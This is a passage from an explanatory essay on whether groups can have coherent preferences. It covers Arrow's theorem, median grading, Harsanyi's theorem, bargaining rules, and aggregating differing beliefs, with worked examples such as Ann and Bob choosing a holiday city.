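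Cycles are only one way to break Arrow's conditions. Sana and colleagues measured how badly several voting rules break independence in 1,070 local elections in Scotland. They removed each candidate in turn, applied the rule again, and counted the pairs of remaining candidates that changed order. They also looked for the pair on which the fewest voters agreed with the final ranking.

One ward in Renfrewshire had five candidates in 2022, so removing each in turn gives 30 chances for a pair to change places. The rules' scores imply that this happened twice under the Borda count, six times when only first choices counted, and eight times under the single transferable vote, the system Scotland uses. The Borda ranking agreed with the majority on every pair. The other two rules each ranked some candidate above another even though only about 31% of voters agreed. Across all the elections, the Borda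 count most often had the best scores on both measures.

These results depend partly on how the researchers interpreted the ballots, since many Scottish voters rank only a few candidates. The single transferable vote is also designed to elect several people rather than to rank every candidate. Still, a voting rule that can violate independence may rarely do so in practice.

Even when majorities form a cycle, some may be much larger than others. Sana and colleagues prove that if a group discards the smallest majorities until no cycle is left and ranks the options by the rest, the largest majority it overrules is as small as possible. If 60% of voters prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 51% prefer C to A, the group can discard the 51% majority and rank the options A, B, C. This method doesn't help Condorcet's three voters, whose majorities are all the same size.

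### Does it matter if cycles never happen?

Ingham argues that the rarity of cycles is no defence of populism. Populists hold that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. This principle is supposed to cover hypothetical elections as well as actual ones, so a single hypothetical election can refute it.

Ingham describes an election in which the citizens are well informed and reasonable, the candidates campaign honestly, and there is no fraud. The voters' preferences happen to form Condorcet's cycle, and candidate B wins by the Borda count. If "the people prefer A to B" means that a majority does, then for every candidate there is another whom the people prefer. The populist must then say that no result of this election could be legitimate, although nobody has done anything wrong. Ingham finds that hard to believe. He thinks the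 example works however unlikely it is, just as an unlikely case can refute a principle in ethics.

A populist could instead define the people's preference by, say, the Borda count, which always puts some candidate at the top. Ingham replies that a claim about whether the people prefer A to B should express what citizens think of A and B, not of C. This is a better defence of independence than Arrow's appeal to what we can observe, because it rests on what "the people prefer A to B" means. If Ingham is right about that meaning, every definition that also respects unanimity and has no dictator makes the people's preferences intransitive in some possible electorate.

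But some electorates do have coherent preferences. The bears collectively prefer warm porridge to hot and hot to cold, even though their majority preferences would have formed a cycle if their tastes had been different. We can say the same of a country whose majority preferences rank the candidates from first to last. Ingham's argument refutes the principle that every legitimate result must express a popular will, but it doesn't show that no electorate has one. Ingham himself calls intransitive group preferences strange but not a contradiction in terms.

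## Can a group have a utility function if strength of preference counts?

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that work from rankings. The Borda count, one such rule, gives only a rough estimate of strength of preference, based on the order of the options. A group could avoid relying on this estimate by asking its members for more than a ranking.

### Grades and approval

Members might grade each option on a scale from excellent to terrible. Suppose Condorcet's three voters do this, and the group ranks the options by their median grades.

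| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Acceptable | Poor |
| 2 | Terrible | Excellent | Poor |
| 3 | Good | Poor | Excellent |
| Median | Good | Acceptable | Poor |

The voters still rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, and a majority still prefers C to A. But the group now ranks A first, B second and C last. This ranking can't contain a cycle, because the grades come in a fixed order.

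In a group with an odd number of members, three or more, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The group's ranking of two options depends only on the grades of those two. If everyone grades A above B, A's median is higher. Nobody is a dictator, because if one member grades A good and B poor while everyone else does the reverse, B has the higher median.

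This works because grades carry more information than rankings. If voter 3 lowers A from good to acceptable, she still ranks the options CAB, but A's median falls to acceptable and A ties with B. Arrow's original independence condition forbids this change, because no voter has changed her mind about whether A or B is better. In a 2012 interview, Arrow said that grading "changes the nature of voting" and acknowledged that his theorem did not cover it.

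Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined version of median grading called majority judgment, insist that voters share a "common language" of grades. Otherwise, we can't tell whether voter 3 likes A less than voter 1 does or is just a harsher grader. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's standards can differ widely enough, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and a result close to Arrow's theorem applies again. Median grading treats one voter's "good" as equal to another's, so it relies on a comparison between people.

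Approval voting has only two grades, and ranks options by how many members approve of them. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) prove that when members judge lotteries by expected utility, a group can treat them equally and meet Arrow's other conditions only if each member likes some options, dislikes the rest, and is indifferent within each class. Approval voting is then the only rule that meets these conditions. It meets independence because a member who approves of just one of two options prefers that one, so the difference between the two options' approval totals depends only on members' preferences between them.

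Few people's preferences are this simple. A voter who ranks A over B and B over C could approve of A alone or of both A and B, depending on where she draws the line. Approval voting then has the same problem as voting with other grades.

### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that a rule takes a utility function for each member, instead of a ranking, and returns a group ranking. Theorists can then specify which features of the utility numbers are meaningful and require the rule to ignore the rest. If only the order of each person's utilities is meaningful, Sen's framework reduces to Arrow's.

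Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent the relative sizes of the differences between options, as well as their order. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing a holiday together. Ann likes Amsterdam best and Cardiff least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 60% chance of Amsterdam and a 40% chance of Cardiff. Bob has the opposite ranking, and finds Bangkok as good as a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam.

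| City | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's utilities multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Cardiff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Bangkok has the highest sum at first, but if we multiply Bob's utilities by 10, Cardiff has the highest sum. This doesn't change Bob's preferences, because the unit of his scale is arbitrary. If we can't compare Ann's gains with Bob's, a sensible rule must give the same result whichever units we choose.

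Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility returns with this requirement. With three or more options, no rule for combining members' utility functions can meet all of Arrow's conditions and also give the same result when each member's zero and unit are changed separately.

The reason is that independence lets the rule use only two numbers from each person when it ranks two options. Ann's utilities for Amsterdam and Cardiff are 1 and 0. If we multiply her scale by 93 and add 7, they become 100 and 7. Other multipliers and constants can turn them into any two numbers in the same order. The rule must treat all these pairs alike, so it can use only the fact that Ann prefers Amsterdam. The relative size of differences helps only when we compare three or more options at once.

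Comparing utility between people removes the obstacle. If we can compare the size of Ann's gains with the size of Bob's losses, the group can rank options by the sum of utilities, as utilitarians propose. If we can instead tell who is worse off, the group can rank options by how well off the worst-off member would be, as in John Rawls's difference principle.

### Normalising the scales

Giving everyone a standard scale doesn't avoid comparing people. Ann's and Bob's utilities already run from 0 for the worst city to 1 for the best. If we add them and rule out any other unit, we assume that the difference between the worst and best city matters equally to Ann and Bob.

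Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that cardinal utilities would not remove Arrow's impossibility even if the group's own preferences were cardinal. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved a version of this for four or more options. They assumed that the members and the group all have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, and that the group respects unanimity. They also assumed a form of independence: the group's preferences over lotteries on a set of options depend only on the members' preferences over those lotteries. Their last condition was continuity, so small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump. The only rules that meet all these conditions copy one member's utility function.

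According to Schmeidler and Kalai, the conjecture is false without continuity. Brandl and Brandt report that Aanund Hylland later found continuity unnecessary. If both claims are right, they must concern slightly different versions of the other conditions.

Adding up normalised utilities violates independence. Suppose Ann reads more about Cardiff and now rates it halfway between her old rating of it and her rating of Amsterdam. Cardiff is still her least favourite city, so its utility stays at 0. But Bangkok is now a fifth of the way from Cardiff to Amsterdam, so its utility for her drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Bangkok's total falls to 0.9, while Amsterdam's is still 1. The group now prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about those two cities.

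Commenters on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a blog post about basing an AI's goals on people's combined wishes, identified the same weakness in normalised sums. One of them, Qiaochu Yuan, also questioned the definition of continuity in Schmeidler and Kalai's proof, under which no other preferences are close to complete indifference.

Brandl and Brandt keep independence and give up transitivity and expected utility. Their group prefers one lottery to another if a randomly chosen member is more likely to prefer the first lottery's prize than the second's. Condorcet's voters still produce a cycle over A, B and C, but for the group an equal chance of each is at least as good as any other lottery. Brandl and Brandt prove that a best lottery always exists, and that their rule is the only one that treats members equally and meets their versions of Arrow's remaining conditions. But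 the rule assumes that each member also compares lotteries by which is more likely to give the prize they prefer, so strength of preference has no effect. The group has numbers for pairs of options, but no utility function that gives each option a number.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi reached a much more favourable result for groups by considering one profile at a time. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed, finite population and a finite set of outcomes. The theorem has three assumptions:

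- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every member considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

The conclusion is that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If we choose any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for each member, there are positive weights such that

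U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

represents the group's preferences over lotteries. The members must agree about the probabilities, since otherwise they could prefer the same lottery for incompatible reasons.

We can see why by thinking of each lottery as a pair of numbers, Ann's expected utility and Bob's. If two lotteries have the same pair, Ann and Bob are both indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the pair.

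Ann's expected utility from a coin toss between two lotteries is halfway between her expected utilities from the two lotteries, and the same is true of Bob's. The group also satisfies the axioms, so the same must be true of its expected utility. This reasoning applies to any other odds too. The group's utility must therefore change at a constant rate as Ann's changes and at a constant rate as Bob's changes. Those rates are the weights, and they must be positive because the group prefers what a member prefers when nobody objects.

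A fourth city shows how much this restricts the group. Suppose Dublin has a utility of 0.4 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob. A coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin. The group must be indifferent between the two tosses. If it assigns 1 to Amsterdam, 1.3 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, it has to assign 0.7 to Dublin, which is the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

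Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use the same idea in a general proof. They identify the options whose utilities can be calculated from those of the others, and show that the group must calculate them in the same way as its members. They also note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to produce many other proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) allows small violations of the unanimity condition and still derives a group utility function that is approximately a weighted sum.

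The weights a group can use depend on the exact form of the unanimity condition. If the condition applied only when everyone was indifferent, some weights could be negative, and the group could count a member's gain as a loss. If it applied only when everyone strictly preferred the same option, the group could give Bob a weight of zero and copy Ann's utility function, which would make Ann a dictator, as in Arrow's theorem.

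### One theorem, many weights

Ann and Bob can satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions and still go to any of the three cities.

| Weights on Ann, Bob | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | Bangkok |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | Amsterdam |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 3 | Cardiff |

The conditions do prevent the group from ranking Bangkok last. Ann and Bob both prefer Bangkok to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff, which is worth only 0.5 to each of them. The group must therefore give Bangkok a higher number than the average of the other two, and so higher than at least one of them. You couldn't tell from Ann and Bob's rankings of the cities alone that they both prefer Bangkok to the coin toss, because they disagree about every pair.

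But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Groups with different weights can all respect unanimity, and a group may change its weights when its members' preferences change. The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility because it allows this change, whereas Arrow's result depends on a connection between the group's rankings for different sets of members' preferences. *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* derives a weighted sum from five other assumptions and concludes that a group needs interpersonal comparisons to find its weights.

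### Equal ranges

Peitler and Schlag begin with Harsanyi's theorem and also require that swapping two members' preferences not change the result. They then look for the weakest changes to Arrow's framework that allow a rule to exist. Arrow assumed that the group ignores preferences about unavailable options, and that making an option unavailable never affects how the group ranks the rest.

They relax two assumptions, one at a time. Each relaxation lets an option matter only if it extends some member's scale by being better or worse for that member than all the remaining options. If there are enough possible options, each relaxation leaves exactly one rule. Both rules add up utilities that run from 0 for a person's worst option to 1 for their best, but one rule considers only the options on the menu, while the other considers every option that could arise in the setting.

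An example from Pearce shows how much this choice matters. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options on the menu, each child's preferred option counts as 1 and the other as 0, so the first option wins by four to one.

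Suppose the setting also includes options in which one of the other four children dies. Each of those children now has death at the bottom of their scale, so losing a toy hardly affects their utility. The first option scores 4, because the sick child gets 0, and the second scores almost 5, so the group chooses the cure.

When a menu has only two options, the menu rule is the same as majority voting. If Condorcet's voters used it on one pair at a time, they would get their usual cycle again. The rule gives a coherent ranking for each menu, but rankings for different menus can conflict.

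The setting rule avoids this but requires a list of everything that could happen. Adding an outcome that terrifies Ann to that list would make all her other preferences count for less, so Bob would gain influence over where they go on holiday. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who is free to choose the context could justify almost any decision. They recommend the menu rule for bargaining and the setting rule for public policy.

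They apply the setting rule to a monopolist that sells to students and adults and has no production costs. It can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
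| Students' surplus as a share of its maximum | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' surplus as a share of its maximum | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Adding up dollars favours the single price. With equal numbers of students and adults, adding up normalised utilities favours separate prices, which average 0.25 per person compared with about 0.19 for the single price. If students make up less than about 29% of the buyers, normalised utilities also favour the single price. The two methods weight the same preferences differently. Adding up dollars treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, while adding up normalised utilities treats each person's whole range as equally important.

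### Utility monsters

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much more out of every resource than other people that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Such a monster is impossible if everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, since nobody can gain more than 1 from any choice. Commenters on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* worried that rules without such limits would give people an incentive to become utility monsters. One suggestion was an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend on the outcomes they want.

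Harsanyi's theorem doesn't force a group to favor a utility monster either. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a blog post that defends weighted sums, drew the objection that they reward utility monsters. Its author replied that the group can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. Until we have a way to compare utilities between people, we can't tell from the monster's preferences that its gains are larger than anyone else's.

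This answer works only if utility is just a representation of preferences. If the monster really feels a thousand times more pleasure than anyone else, a small weight prevents it from taking everything, but the group is then counting its pleasure for less. Equal ranges have the reverse problem, because someone who finds all the options almost equally good has as much influence as someone whose life depends on the choice.

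### Bargaining

Ann and Bob could also settle the matter by asking what they would agree to as negotiators. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get if talks failed. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the same outcome still wins. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utilities with another's.

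Suppose that if they can't agree, they will stay at home, which is as bad for each of them as their least favourite city. The products of their gains are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.42 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff, and no lottery does better than Bangkok. But if staying at home has a utility of 0.5 for Ann, she gains only 0.1 from Bangkok, and the best agreement becomes a lottery with a 37.5% chance of Amsterdam and a 62.5% chance of Bangkok. Ann likes the three cities as much as before, but she gets a better deal because staying at home is less bad for her. Nash's rule may predict how people bargain, but it also favours those who have less to lose if they don't reach an agreement.

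The lottery is also a problem for group utility. A group that maximises expected utility can never strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes, because an average can't be higher than every number in it. But a group that follows Nash's rule prefers the lottery to both Amsterdam and Bangkok.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule, which gives both bargainers the same fraction of the most they could gain. If staying at home is worth 0 to both, the rule selects a lottery with a 1/11 chance of Amsterdam and a 10/11 chance of Bangkok, which gives each an expected utility of about 0.64. Again, the rule selects the lottery over a certain trip to either city. Peitler and Schlag prove that neither rule always chooses as a group with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences would.

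### Imagining other people's lives

Harsanyi himself thought that people could make the comparisons. In a second argument, he imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group, and must choose a policy before learning which. If the observer satisfies the axioms, she ranks policies by the average of the members' utilities. (Rawls later used a similar thought experiment, but argued that people in that position would protect whoever ended up worst off.)

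To make this choice, the observer needs what philosophers call extended preferences. She must be able to compare being Ann in Amsterdam, with Ann's tastes, to being Bob in Cardiff, with Bob's tastes. These comparisons put both people's utilities on one scale, which fixes the weights.

But different observers may give different answers. If Ann imagines both lives, she may conclude that the difference between the best and worst city matters twice as much for her as for Bob. Bob may think it matters three times as much for him as for Ann. Ann's weights favour Amsterdam and Bob's favour Cardiff. The group now has to combine two sets of extended preferences, which is the kind of problem it started with. Harsanyi believed that anyone with the same biology and history would make the same comparisons. But Ann and Bob have different histories, so his reply doesn't settle whose comparisons they should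 use.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng instead defends comparisons between people with a unit drawn from experience, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If each such increase counts equally, no matter whose it is, everyone's happiness has a common unit. But a person who notices finer differences would then count for more, even if her best and worst days felt no more extreme than anyone else's. The method also measures only happiness, and Ann may want things for other reasons.

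None of these methods is neutral, because each weights individuals' gains by a standard that people can reasonably reject. But a group that adopts one set of weights and keeps to it has a coherent ranking of every lottery over its options.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that he had shown only that the group should add up its members' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure how well their lives go.

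Ann finds Bangkok as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of Amsterdam and a 40% chance of Cardiff. Bangkok might give her 60% of the benefit of going to Amsterdam instead of Cardiff. Or it might give her only 36% of that benefit, and she might still find it as good as the lottery because she dislikes risk. Both explanations fit her choices among lotteries.

Suppose each person's welfare is the square of their utility. Bangkok then gives Ann 0.36 and Bob 0.49, a total of 0.85, while Amsterdam and Cardiff each give a total of 1. A utilitarian who wanted to maximise total welfare would choose Amsterdam or Cardiff, but with equal weights Bangkok still has the highest sum of utilities. Each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, so adding up utilities gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Giving them more weight is called prioritarianism, which utilitarians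 reject.

Harsanyi replied that anyone who chooses policies by adding up these utilities is a utilitarian, and that he saw little to gain by refusing to call the utilities welfare. Sen imagined a conversation in which a character who seems to speak for Harsanyi asks what separate welfare numbers could stand for, and complains that he can't relate them to observed behaviour. The other character answers that they come from introspection.

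Greaves denies that a concept has content only if we can measure it, an assumption that might explain Harsanyi's reply. She also rejects Sen's apparent assumption that finding a concept intuitive is enough to give it content. In her view, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale. People could say that Bangkok was better for Ann than Cardiff, but there was probably no fact about whether the benefit was 60% or 36% as large as that of Amsterdam. She concludes that Harsanyi was free to use lotteries to make the word precise, and that the dispute with Sen and Weymark is about language.

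Greaves's argument works only if we have no independent way to tell how large a benefit is. Someone who thinks the smallest noticeable step in happiness is a real unit of benefit can still ask whether it matches Ann's choices under risk. Greaves also accepts a second objection, that Harsanyi's theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism unless something else makes the weights equal. In either case, the group has a utility function, and the dispute is about whether maximising it amounts to maximising welfare.

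### When a coin toss seems fairer

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that a group should satisfy the expected utility axioms. Suppose Ann and Bob both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and it would help them equally. If the group's utility function weights their utilities equally, giving the dose to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. Tossing a coin is then just as good as either, because its expected utility is the average of two equal numbers. But many people think the toss is better, since it gives both of them a chance.

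If the group strictly prefers the toss, it violates independence. The toss and "Ann for certain" both give Ann the dose on heads, so they differ only in who gets it on tails. Under independence, preferring the toss to "Ann for certain" therefore requires the group to prefer Bob to Ann. By the same reasoning, preferring the toss to "Bob for certain" requires it to prefer Ann to Bob.

The axioms let a group with equal weights toss a coin to break a tie, but this defends them only when there is a tie. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines six people who all want an indivisible slice of pie. If one of them likes pie slightly more than the others, the weighted sum of their utilities is higher if she gets the slice than if they roll a die for it.

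Another defence describes the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss" may be a better outcome than "Ann gets the medicine because someone picked her". A group that prefers the toss then doesn't violate independence, because the toss and the direct choice lead to different outcomes. But Harsanyi's third assumption requires the group to be indifferent between any two outcomes that every member finds equally good, so the group can value the fair toss for its own sake only if at least one member does.

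A group that prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the medicine also has to explain why it doesn't toss again when the coin lands heads, since it could again choose between the two. It can answer that Bob has already had his chance. That seems a good reason, but it makes the past relevant to the present choice. Gustafsson rejects this in his money-pump arguments, while Thornley accepts it in defending gaps in preferences.

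Fairness might instead mean that people should end up equally well off. A group can hold this view and satisfy the expected utility axioms, but then it may go against everyone's wishes. Suppose the group can toss a coin between Ann and Bob, with utility 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or give each of them 0.49 for certain. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, but a group that cares enough about equality will choose the certain 0.49.

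Another example in the same discussion is a group that always helps whoever is worst off. Ann's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 1 and 4, and Bob's are 4, 1 and 0. The group will have to choose either between the first two outcomes or between the last two, with equal probability. If it protects the worst-off person, it picks the middle outcome either way, and each person gets 1. If it maximises the sum of utilities, it picks the first outcome in one case and the last in the other, and each person's expected utility is 2. Before they know which choice the group will face, both Ann and Bob would rather it maximised the sum.

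This argument supports keeping to fixed weights across many decisions, where a person's gains on one occasion can make up for losses on another. It is weaker for a single dose of medicine, since the person who loses may never get anything in return.

### Paperclips or staples

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, raised a related problem in reply to *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. He imagined two agents. One gets utility 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same utility function for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. They could instead let a single agent act for them both, provided this left neither worse off than fighting would.

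A coin toss for the whole universe would satisfy both sides, since each would have an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.3. But Harsanyi's group has no reason to insist on the toss. If it weights the sides equally, guaranteed paperclips, guaranteed staples and the toss are all equally good, and if it doesn't, the favoured side gets everything. Yet both sides will join only if a lottery gives each at least a 30% chance of getting the universe.

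Any weighted sum respects unanimity here, because it ranks the toss above the fight, as both sides do. The expected utility axioms conflict instead with the further demand that nobody lose by joining. Dai traces this conflict to the possible agreements lying on a straight line, along which one side loses exactly as much as the other gains. If each side valued half the universe at 0.6, a split would be worth 1.2 in total, and a group with equal weights would choose it over giving either side everything.

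The post's author expects real people, after reflection, to be more willing to compromise than Dai's agents, and accepts that agents like these may lose out. Another commenter objected that a demand to make no one worse off would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave, since freeing the slave would make the kidnapper worse off. Dai replied that the demand comes from bargaining, not altruism. Someone who expects to lose from an agreement has a reason to block it, whether or not she deserves what she has.

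Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed tossing a coin first and then having the joint agent maximise the winner's utility function. Before the toss, each side expects 0.5, and afterwards the joint agent satisfies all the axioms. But the losing side then expects 0 if it keeps the agreement and 0.3 if it can still fight, so the agreement has to be binding.

Dai accepted that the proposal technically works but found it unsatisfying. The two sides have to choose the 50–50 lottery themselves, and the joint agent only carries out the result. In his view, if they can act on their shared preferences only by picking a utility function at random, those preferences do not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

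## Can a group be treated as one agent when its members differ in beliefs, patience or income?

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the theorem assumes that the members agree about probabilities. People who share a business or a government may agree about the odds of a coin toss, but they often disagree about what their plans will lead to. Such a group can fail to act like a single agent even when its members agree on how to add up gains and losses.

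### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Suppose Ann and Bob both claim to own a boat, and can either drop the matter or go to court. In court, the winner gains 10 units of utility, the loser loses 10, and each loses 1 more to fees. Ann thinks she has a 0.9 chance of winning, while Bob thinks she has a 0.1 chance. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7, so both want to go to court.

An agent with the average of the two people's beliefs and values would not go to court. It would give each side an even chance of winning and value either verdict at 0, because one person's gain cancels the other's loss. Going to court would therefore have an expected utility of −1, from the fee. This holds whatever the agent believes about who would win, as long as it weights the two people's utilities equally.

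Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this conflict is general. They assumed that a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. The group must also adopt any belief its members all share, and never choose an option when every member expects the same alternative to be better. The only procedures that meet these conditions copy one member's beliefs.

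Samuelson's answer to Arrow, that a society needs a ranking for only one profile, doesn't help here. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered a single profile in which the members and the group all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities. Apart from special cases, if the group prefers an option whenever all its members strictly prefer it, the group has a dictator. If it must also prefer an option that is better for some members and no worse for the rest, no group preference meets the conditions. The special cases include groups whose members all have the same beliefs or all have the same values.

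Two side bets show why. Suppose a bookmaker offers Ann a bet that pays her 1 if she wins the case and costs her 8 if she loses. She expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and the bet makes no difference to Bob. A group that gives Ann's utility any weight must want her to take it, so it must put her chance of winning above 8/9. If the bookmaker offers Bob the mirror-image bet, the same reasoning requires the group to put her chance below 1/9, and no probability meets both conditions. The group could ignore Bob's utility and adopt Ann's beliefs, and it would still choose every option that both strictly prefer, but this would make Ann a dictator.

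### Spurious unanimity

Perhaps a group shouldn't always do what its members unanimously want. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two men who agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, calling off the duel 0, and dying −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each man puts his own chance at 85% or more, so they agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win. Mongin named this problem "spurious unanimity" in 1997, according to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022).

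Gilboa and colleagues therefore require less of the group. If all its members are indifferent between two options and agree on the probability of every outcome, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Further conditions are needed to make all the weights positive.

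Surprisingly, the condition settles the group's beliefs about events on which the members disagree. The proof starts with an event, such as rain tomorrow, to which everyone gives a probability of 1/2. Each member is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give rain a probability of 1/2. Suppose there were two events that each member considered equally likely, but the group did not. From pieces of these events and their opposites, we could build another event to which every member, but not the group, gave a probability of 1/2, which the first step rules out. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows that it must be a weighted average of them.

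A group can give a member's beliefs a different weight from that member's values. For example, a town could rely on its engineers to judge whether a bridge will stand and on its residents to decide whether they want one.

A group of this kind will sometimes reject a plan that every member favours. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa accepted this for a panel of experts. If all of them prefer one option, but their average probabilities and average utilities favour another, he thought the averages were the better guide. Ann and Bob differ from the panel because they are deciding about their own boat and money. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

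### Beliefs that change with evidence

Another problem with averaging beliefs is that the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after it learns something new. Suppose a witness gives evidence that is nine times as likely if Ann is going to win as if she is going to lose. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, Ann's estimate of her chance of winning rises from 0.9 to about 0.99, and Bob's rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The average of their new estimates is about 0.74. But if the group had averaged their old estimates first, it would have started at 0.5, and Bayes' rule would have raised that to 0.9.

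Assuming continuity and a minimal form of unanimity, Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group can both maximise expected utility and follow Bayes' rule, but only if it adds up its members' values and combines their beliefs geometrically. For two members who count equally, combining beliefs geometrically means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Before the evidence, Ann's odds of 9 to 1 and Bob's of 1 to 9 give the group even odds. Afterwards, Ann's odds of 81 to 1 and Bob's of 1 to 1 give the group odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, as Bayes' rule requires. The group would still refuse to go to court at the start, so this method also overrides their agreement.

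### Plans that settle bets

A group can instead choose only plans that every member would accept by their own judgment. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what such a plan looks like when one agent acts for two people. In their example, the two people, here called Ann and Bob, are about to receive a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Ann is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

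Neither of them cares about the colour. But if they agree that Ann gets the whole cake if the colour is red and Bob gets it if the colour is green, each expects 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this plan. Whatever the colour, it gives Ann the whole cake if her share of the weight is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake if her share is below 1/3, and splits the cake if her share is in between.

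A plan is efficient if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a plan is efficient only if the agent starts with some pair of weights and, as evidence comes in, multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent has observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Ann ends up with nine tenths of the weight, so she gets the whole cake. If two people have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the agent maximises Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

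In one sense, an agent that follows an efficient plan is coherent. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that the agent acts as if a weighted coin had selected either Ann's world, where events follow her beliefs and her utility function is the correct one, or Bob's world, where the same is true of his. A red cake is evidence that the agent is in Ann's world. But this makes the colour of a cake evidence about whose wishes ought to count, an interpretation Critch calls "a bit unnatural".

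The bet also offers no overall gain if the same probability of red is used for both people. If that probability is *p*, Ann expects 30*p* and Bob expects 30(1 − *p*), for a total of 30, whereas splitting the cake gives a total of 40. Their agreement to bet is therefore spurious in Mongin's sense. This doesn't justify stopping two adults from betting a cake, but a government that cared less about citizens whose forecasts had failed would be hard to defend.

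Critch also lists practical limits. The result assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Ann hasn't, she may do better to learn from him than to bet against him. People may have an incentive to lie about their beliefs. Efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights, since a plan that serves only Ann is efficient. The plan works only if the person who loses the bet keeps to it.

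### Differences in patience

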